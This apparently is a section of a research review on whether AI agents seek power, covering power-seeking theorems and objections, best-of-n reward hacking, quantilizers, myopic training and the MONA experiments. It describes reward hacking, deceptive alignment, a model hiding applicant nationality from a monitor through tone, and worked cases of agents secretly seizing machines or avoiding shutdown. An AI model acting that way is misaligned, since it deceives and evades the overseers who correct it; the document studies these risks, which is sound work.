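Turner and colleagues assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops that assumption and studies agents that have randomly drawn goals and choose whatever gives the best outcome on average. In this framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

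Tarsney proved that if one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the one with more possibilities. If the larger set of possibilities extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the first, weaker condition, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing, which leads to whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed, and it also has other options.

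Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and this reasoning may not settle such cases. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

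| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it can rule one out | Chance of success if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To achieve one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the power to prevent outcomes, while one that is hard to please prefers the power to bring them about. Tarsney generalised this result and proved that no complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

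The prediction is more useful when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome will do well at almost any goal, so Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted by such power unless gaining it has very serious drawbacks or their alternatives are already good. The theory predicts much less in a world where many powerful agents limit one another.

The worked model suggests that plans for gaining near-absolute power, which nearly every agent would prefer, are also among the hardest for a limited search to find. Such plans probably take many steps, most of which bring no benefit if the last one fails. This inference would fail for an agent that had a short route or very good suggestions.

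### Thorstad's objections and some replies

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that power can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. For example, money from robbing a bank would help the philosopher David Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob one even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this claim.

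One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues is that their main results concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without disempowering anyone.

In another objection, developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would realise that all these states are much the same. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, Thorstad argues, it isn't much evidence about ordinary shutdown either.

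The last objection is that swapping rewards around shows little about any real agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and is strongly opposed to robbing her. Being able to write down the reversed preferences doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the number of bad preferences one can write down, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to have them.

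Tarsney's definitions suggest a reply to the Dreamland objection, although Tarsney doesn't discuss it. An agent outside Dreamland can presumably count sheep too. If it can do everything outside that it could do inside, and more, it has more power outside, however many states Dreamland contains. The same comparison favours survival over shutdown, without counting states or swapping rewards.

The objection about swapped rewards is harder to answer. A count of possible goals is at best a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent, and developers do try to choose good goals. Turner and colleagues accept this, but add that it may be hard to specify goals without bad incentives. Carlsmith repeats Ben Garfinkel's comparison with cars, in which the fact that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. Carlsmith considers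 it an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI's motives as reliably as engineers assemble cars. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their own work, also maintain that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

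Thorstad's case that AI systems will have decent goals rests partly on language models' grasp of morality. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research, and explained why. This shows that the model can recognise the moral objection when asked about it, but doesn't show that the objection would determine which plan it carries out. An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and argues that those who expect a catastrophe must show that AI systems will lack the motivation.

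Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that AI agents will disempower humanity. His objections are weaker against claims about smaller harms, because an agent that takes over another team's machines, or keeps running after being told to stop, needs only a modest preference for its task over the interests of the people affected.

### From finding a plan to choosing it

The factors that decide the choice in Carlsmith's account apply to lesser forms of power-seeking as well as to takeover. One simple way to combine them, which Carlsmith does not use, is that the agent chooses the harmful plan if

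p × (S − I) + (1 − p) × F > B.

Here p is the plan's chance of success, S is the value of its result to the agent, I is the strength of the agent's objection to the means, F is the value of failing, and B is the value of the best harmless option. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | S | I | F | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | −100 | 60 | 84% |
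| Better harmless option | 100 | 10 | −100 | 80 | 95% |
| Failure costs nothing | 100 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 67% |
| Strong objection to the means | 100 | 50 | −100 | 60 | Never worth it |

In every row, the agent has found the plan and values the result more than its harmless option, but it may still reject the plan. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover pay little attention to these trade-offs because they assume that success is almost guaranteed. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to make one paperclip takes over the world so that it can check the paperclip again and again. Carlsmith replies that the attempt would look much less attractive if it had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed.

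People who discussed the essay online disagreed about how good the harmless option would be. One argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy them, so it would choose a violent takeover only if that were better than trade. Another expected AI systems to share so few human values that they would place almost no value on the harmless option.

The number of workable plans affects both whether an agent finds one and whether it is willing to choose it. An agent with a firm objection to lying or killing can look for a plan that technically involves neither, and such a plan is more likely to exist when there are more workable plans. In the worked model, suppose 100 scattered plans would work and the agent's objections rule out 90 of them. A planner that keeps 4 options at each of six steps then finds an acceptable plan 23% of the time, compared with 93% without the objections.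 A planner that keeps 8 options at each of four steps still finds one more than 99% of the time.

Objections work better if the plans have something in common. Carlsmith suggests that if an AI could take over only by particular means, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, even fairly imprecise training against those means might be enough. In the model, if all 100 plans require a lie and the agent will not lie, it rejects them all, however widely or deeply it searches.

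## Does considering more options turn up more harmful ones?

A broader search is more likely to include a harmful option, but the agent chooses that option only if it scores higher than the harmless ones. In experiments with language models, considering more answers led to more unsafe choices with one scorer and fewer with another. These experiments tested single answers, so they provide little evidence about plans that an agent carries out over many steps.

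### Finding an exploit and choosing it

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest kind of broad search. A language model writes n separate answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Increasing n adds breadth but no depth, because the system compares finished answers and doesn't work out what would follow from them.

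Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit, such as code that passes a test by tampering with it. The chance that n answers include at least one exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 0.63 for 1,000 answers. How often the system returns an exploit depends on the scorer:

| Answers sampled | Exploit outscores everything else | 1% of answers outscore the exploit | Scores are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
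| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% | 0.1% |

If exploits always get the top score, the system returns one whenever the sample contains one, so the risk rises with the number of samples. If 1% of answers score even higher, the risk peaks at about 95 samples and then falls almost to zero, because a large sample nearly always contains one of those better answers. More breadth can therefore raise the risk, lower it, or raise it and then lower it.

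### How far best-of-n moves from the original behaviour

Researchers often measure how much a selection method changes a model's behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they compare how likely each answer is with and without selection, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average this over the answers the method returns. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

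The formula comes from ranking answers by score. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n answers, the probability density of u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The logarithm of this density averages log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, that is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for n = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats. The true figure is lower if the model repeats itself, and zero if it always gives the same answer.

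The slow growth is limited reassurance, because the divergence is an average and can stay small even when a rare answer becomes much more likely. Best-of-n can make any particular answer up to n times as likely. With 16 samples, an exploit that always gets the top score goes from 0.1% of answers to 1.6%, although the divergence is only 1.84 nats.

### Over-optimising an imperfect score

A reward model's score only approximates what people want. *Over-optimisation*, a form of reward hacking, happens when selecting harder for the score lowers the true quality. One cause is the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and the top-scoring answer is likewise often one that the reward model overrated.

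Overrating alone doesn't make extra breadth harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is real on average, so more samples still help. For quality to fall, the scorer's errors must be different or worse among the highest-scoring answers. For example, a reward model trained on answers in which longer meant better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

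Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected answers with the smaller models and graded them with the large one. As n increased, the true score rose and then fell, following

true score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better final answers.

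Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, that is about 150 samples, and quality doesn't fall back to its starting level until about 24 million. If this formula holds, over-optimisation through breadth alone is slow. Gao and colleagues warned that it might not hold for models that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate the scorer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they also found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of training data.

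### When more samples help and when they hurt

Later work has tried to predict when quality will start to fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n increases, for example by rising and then falling. A developer who can measure true quality on some examples can therefore look for the best n.

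In one experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, a model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The score matched true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, best-of-n did noticeably worse from about 50 samples onwards than a method that favoured high scores without always taking the highest, and whose average quality was about 10% higher. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Quality again rose and then fell in some runs.

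Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved an upper limit on how much quality best-of-n loses compared with a good way of answering. Leaving out constants, the limit has the form

A/n + ε × √n,

where A is larger when the model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the scorer's typical error. More samples make it likelier that a good answer is available, but also give the scorer more chances to make a serious mistake. If A is 5 and ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.53 for 10 samples, 0.15 for 100 and 0.32 for 1,000.

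They also had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer maths questions and used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
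| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

On school maths, considering the same number of options made answers worse with the weakest scorer and much better with stronger scorers. The bad answers were wrong rather than dangerous, but the effect of considering more options on harmful plans could also depend on the scorer.

Huang and colleagues also proposed a method that limits how strongly very high scores influence the choice. With the weakest scorer on school maths, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is too small to distinguish from zero. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes another cautious method. Its accuracy on the same kind of problem kept improving with more samples, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured success by how often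 an answer wins a comparison with another. Ordinary best-of-n was still open to reward hacking by this measure, but they proved that a modified version was not.

### Unsafe answers that pass a safety filter

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether breadth leads to more unsafe choices. It covers systems that remove answers a safety filter rejects, then return the highest-scoring answer that remains. The filter sometimes lets an unsafe answer through, and that answer may score highest.

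The researchers took 714 test prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier labeled the chosen answer as safe or unsafe. They then repeated the selection with a different reward model, using the same answers and filter.

| Unsafe choices | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
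|---|---|---|
| With 1 answer | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| With 256 answers | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe answer passed the filter (256 answers) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored every safe one (256 answers) | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Both reward models chose from the same answers, so the difference must come from how they ranked them. With 256 answers, there was almost always a safe option. Most unsafe choices happened because the reward model ranked an unsafe answer above the safe ones, and with the Beaver model this became more common as the number of answers grew.

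Wachi and colleagues also show that a filter's average accuracy can be misleading. In one simulation, only 1% of answers were unsafe but passed the filter. The scorer's errors were five times larger for these answers than for safe ones, so with enough answers to choose from, the highest score almost always went to an unsafe one. The share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one answer to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the answers that passed the filter did not increase the share.

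The prompts were adversarial and the classifier can make mistakes, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary systems choose unsafe answers. The theory assumes that the model writes each answer independently. An agent that uses scores to decide where to search next might find the scorer's mistakes faster, but Wachi and colleagues did not test this.

### The case for breadth

Suppose a fifth of the plans an agent generates are harmful. If it takes the first one, it acts harmfully 20% of the time. If it compares ten independent plans and always scores harmless ones higher, it acts harmfully only when all ten are harmful, about once in ten million times. But if it always scores harmful plans higher, it chooses a harmful one 89% of the time.

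A broader search can also help when an agent's scoring ignores harm, because the search may find a harmless option good enough that the harmful plan is no longer worthwhile. In the earlier example, the agent short of computing power might discover that it can finish the job with half the machines, so it would gain little from taking over another team's.

The safety benefit of considering more options depends on how much they differ. Ten versions of the same plan provide little protection, and sampling more answers doesn't help if the model never generates one that is both good and harmless. So the number of options is a poor measure of safety unless we also know how different they are and how the agent ranks them.

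### Quantilizers

If the highest-scoring options are the ones most likely to exploit a flaw in the score, a planner could deliberately avoid always taking the best. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
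2. Rank these actions by expected score.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, keeping the same relative weights.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses from the top 10% of actions. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it behaves like a planner that always takes the top-scoring action.

An action that has probability D in the base distribution has a probability of at most D/q under the quantilizer. So if harm is never negative,

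expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

If a person would take a certain harmful action one time in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most one time in 100, no matter how highly the action scores.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, since it makes any answer at most n times as likely. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls it simpler and almost as good as a quantilizer. Both best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can increase expected harm at most tenfold, but the quantilizer's choice scores higher than 95% of base actions on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer.

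The strength of the guarantee depends on how rarely the base distribution produces harmful actions. If people would take a catastrophic action once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might take it once in 10,000. A smaller q gives better scores but weaker protection. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can underestimate an action's true value. Without that limit, a quantilizer could pass over actions whose unmeasured benefits offset the harm of others, so in the worst case the only safe choice is imitating the base distribution.

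Repeated decisions are another problem, because an agent that quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.1 could make a particular six-step sequence up to a million times as likely as in the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the limit at ten times, but would require a base distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient way to calculate what the agent should do, at least when the number of possible situations is finite. However, one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

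Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Each task had a flawed score, and people provided between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations. For example, the hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained only to maximise those points fell over. On all three tasks, quantilizers had better true performance than systems trained this way. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

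## Does a shorter horizon make an agent safer?

Training an agent to pursue only near-term rewards removes one reason for it to gather power or hide its aims. In three small test environments, this training prevented exploits that ordinary training produced. However, it doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, it relies on an overseer with good judgement, and it can make an agent less capable. A slightly longer horizon can also be worse than either a shorter or a much longer one, because the agent may foresee the gain from a harmful act but not the consequences of getting caught.

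Most of the work in this section concerns the optimisation horizon, not the depth of lookahead. The language models that seemed to choose four-in-a-row moves by looking one ply ahead may still have been rewarded in training for winning whole games.

### Why indifference to the future might help

Carlsmith argues that long-term objectives give an agent time to gain power and use it, and can also make a temporary sacrifice worthwhile, such as behaving well for months in order to be released. An agent with short-term objectives has less reason to make such a sacrifice, or to hold on to power once its task is over. The theorems on power-seeking also support this, since keeping options open matters less to an agent that gives later rewards little weight.

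Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a system that fetches coffee has a reason to survive only until it delivers the coffee. They worry more about *broadly scoped goals*, which apply over long periods, on large scales or in unfamiliar situations.

A system with such a goal could have a reason to hide it during training. Suppose its goal favours one action while training rewards another. If the system considers only immediate results, it takes the action its goal favours, and training changes it until it stops. If it considers the long run, it takes the rewarded action throughout training, which leaves no behaviour to correct, and it can act on its goal after release. This is called *deceptive alignment*.

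A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much patience this takes. Acting on its own goal is worth 1 point per round to the system, but the first time it does so in training, its developers remove the goal and it earns nothing more. Training lasts 10 rounds and is followed by 100 rounds of use. Acting on the goal immediately is worth 1 point, while waiting is worth

γ¹⁰ × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ),

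where γ is the discount factor. Waiting is better if γ is above about 0.84. If training lasts 100 rounds instead of 10, γ has to be above about 0.97. The system must also be able to predict that its developers would correct it, so concealment requires both foresight and concern for the future.

Short-term training doesn't guarantee short-term goals, though. Ngo and colleagues point out that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A goal could similarly extend to longer periods, especially since "follow instructions" is simpler to represent than "follow instructions until a particular step". Carlsmith doubts that developers can reliably produce short-term objectives while they select systems by performance and have little direct control over the systems' goals. But he adds that myopia is a fairly coarse property, so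 it may be easier to instil and check than most. Even with short-term goals, a very capable system might do a lot of harm in a short time.

### A proposed ban on capable long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In an interview with the lead author, Michael Cohen, an interviewer from the Center for AI Policy described the paper's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The definition covers both kinds of horizon, because the agent must be designed to pursue distant results and must be able to predict them.

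The case for a ban starts from an agent that tries to maximise its reward. People can withhold the reward, so the agent has a strong incentive to take control away from them if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues think safety tests are unlikely to reveal whether an agent would do this. A realistic test would have to give the agent a real opportunity to escape. A fake opportunity works only if the agent doesn't recognise it as fake, because otherwise the agent has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen warned in the interview that tests could work for years and then fail with the first agent able to recognise them as tests.

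Cohen said that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to build one that wouldn't escape human control even if it could. The proposed ban could be relaxed once researchers work out how.

Regulators would need a way to decide which agents are capable enough to ban. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025), the only specific measure Cohen and colleagues suggest is the computing power used in training. That measure could miss agents that get much of their ability from searching while they run. For example, FLARE used tree search to make a small language model outperform a much stronger one on some tasks, without the computing power needed to train a larger model.

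Osogami suggests limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. An agent's actions are easy to count, though this rule limits neither the optimisation horizon nor the depth of lookahead. But a harmful plan can be short. Osogami is mainly concerned about sequences of thousands or millions of actions, while the earlier example of taking over another team's machines needed only six steps.

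Cohen has also proposed an agent that can see far ahead but has no reason to care about distant results. The agent talks to one person in a sealed room and tries to maximise its reward for the current session only. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the session before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen acknowledges that this design would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the outside world.

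### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a less restrictive Google DeepMind method for shortening the optimisation horizon. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

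reward now + expected later rewards.

An early step therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible, including an exploit. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement by an overseer:

reward now + overseer's approval.

The overseer can be a person or another AI system. It bases its approval on how useful it expects the step to be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

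Suppose an agent can take a sensible first step that leads to a reward of 6, or an odd one that sets up an exploit with a reward of 10. Neither step gives any immediate reward. Ordinary training favours the exploit. If the overseer gives the sensible step an approval of 5 and the odd step an approval of 1, MONA favours the sensible step. The overseer can rate the odd step low without recognising the exploit, as long as it sees no good reason for the step.

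Farquhar and colleagues proved, in a simplified causal model, that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control situations or rewards after the current step. The proof is about what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave. An agent could pursue a longer exploit because of something it learned earlier, or find one by accident. MONA also doesn't limit the depth of lookahead, so an agent trained with it could still work out consequences many steps ahead.

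### Three tests with a built-in exploit

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The code passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones.

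MONA used the same rewards, but the first step got no credit for the success of the second. The model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, which makes the experiment less realistic.

The second environment tested whether a model would learn to hide information from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers set up the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The monitor penalised any mention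 of nationality in the summary.

With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and the switch made no difference.

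The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it used tone instead. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4-by-4 grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

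Here the researchers could vary the horizon from one move to the full 50. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one move pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons more often blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with at least one horizon length performed well without using the camera exploit. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, agents could have a longer horizon before they started using the exploit. In practice, developers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

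These agents chose each move by calculating the best result within their horizon, so their optimisation horizon was also their depth of lookahead. This experiment is therefore the most direct evidence in the paper that looking further ahead can help an agent find an exploit. The results with language models concern only the optimisation horizon, because nobody measured how far ahead those models looked.

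MONA also worked with neural networks on Camera Dropbox. Even a network that started out always blocking the camera learned to stop, so MONA doesn't prevent the exploit merely by keeping the agent from discovering it.

All three environments contained an exploit by design, and two of them lasted only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a fourth, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but ended up competing, as they did under MONA, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

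### The cost in performance

MONA almost by definition lowers the total reward an agent earns in training, because ordinary training optimizes that total directly. In the three test environments the lower reward was desirable, since the extra reward came from exploits. The drawback is that an agent may not learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The usual example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it.

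How much performance MONA sacrifices depends on the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best behaviour if the approval perfectly predicts the later reward that the best behaviour would earn. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and fix most exploits in other ways.

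### Approval can bring the exploit back

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The optimisation horizon was still one step, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the copy make the "correct" decision.

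The safest approval comes from an overseer who considers how they would finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful a step looks without seeing what the agent does next. Asking a more knowledgeable judge is riskier. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden information and predict a high reward, so the overseer would approve the exploit without realizing it. If the approval is the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

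*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from an imperfect, learned overseer. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of the exploit. The difference between these estimates was the approval. The table compares the best run with results that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural networks.

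| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the exploit | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The learned overseer prevented the exploit, but the agent rarely did the task as intended. Heath notes that an agent failing at everything has no opportunity to exploit anything. The training was also hundreds of times shorter, and most settings were tried only once. With more training, the agent might learn the task or the exploit, so these results don't show whether MONA works with a learned overseer. Heath took the figures in the first two columns from the released data and did not repeat the full experiment.

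### Exploits that take one step

MONA can't prevent an exploit that earns reward within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Similarly, a chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. An agent trained with MONA also has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the current step, since the overseer's approval is part of its reward.

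Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are usually easier to check than long strategies, and that developers should make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. This works less well if one action can set off many others. An agent that writes and runs a program may count as taking one step, even though the program takes a thousand steps. Developers may have to make the steps smaller for more capable agents.

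### Incentives that myopic training hides

A system that learns only from immediate results can still influence the data it receives later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, studies the incentives this creates. Suppose a system recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could improve its score by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

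The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the system would tend to learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. Myopic training can keep a present incentive from being revealed. In the example, driving users away would still raise the score, but a system that gets credit only for its next prediction isn't rewarded for learning to do it.

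It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A system might fail to act on a revealed incentive because it had too little training, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple environments, which they call unit tests, where they could be confident that a system would act on any incentive its training revealed.

Developers could reveal a hidden incentive unintentionally. Suppose every version of the recommendation system trains only on the next click, but each month the company keeps whichever of ten versions has the best monthly score. This favours any version that happens to drive away unpredictable users. Each version's training is myopic, but the whole process has an optimisation horizon of at least a month. A developer who wants a short horizon therefore has to consider how the company selects systems as well as how it trains them.

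### Foresight can restrain an agent or teach it to hide

An agent that looks further ahead may notice that a harmful plan will fail. In this invented example, an agent can take over another team's machines. If it does, it loses 1 point at the first step and gains 10 at the third. At the sixth step someone discovers the takeover and the agent loses 30 points, unless it gives up 3 points at the second step to hide the evidence.

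| Agent considers results up to | Leave the machines alone | Take them openly | Take them secretly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Leave them alone |
| Step 4 | 0 | +9 | +6 | Take them openly |
| Step 6 | 0 | −21 | +6 | Take them secretly |

If the agent couldn't hide the harm, looking six steps ahead would lead it to leave the machines alone. Whether foresight produces restraint or concealment therefore depends on how well people can detect the harm. The agent that looks four steps ahead behaves badly but gets caught, which makes it easier to correct than the one that looks six steps ahead and hides the harm. Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument about hiding a goal during training.

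The agent in the middle row may ignore the sixth step because its search stops too early or because it doesn't care what happens then. The table is the same in both cases, but more computing power would change only the first kind of agent, because a deeper search would make it notice that it will be caught.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a longer optimisation horizon leads to a worse result. An agent chooses between two paths of three steps. If it looks one step ahead, it picks the path that earns 91 points in total, but if it looks two steps ahead, it picks the path that loses 91. Rewards of +1, −10 and +100 on the first path and −1, +10 and −100 on the second would produce this result. An agent that considers all three steps picks the better path again. So a developer who can't make an agent fully myopic shouldn't assume that a slightly longer horizon is only slightly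 riskier.

### Will people want short-sighted agents?

Carlsmith's other doubt about myopia is that people have long-term aims and will want AI systems to pursue them, for example by running factories and companies or managing scientific experiments. Short-term systems could do parts of this work and even write long-term plans for people to carry out. But a company that keeps people involved may be slower than a competitor that doesn't.

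MONA reduces this conflict because the overseer gives its approval during training, and the agent can then carry out long tasks by itself. But an agent trained on final results will usually still earn a higher measured reward, and buyers and developers may not be able to tell whether the difference comes from better work or from exploits. In the programming experiment, the model that passed more of its own tests wrote worse code than the other model.

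## Can harmful strategies arise without lookahead?

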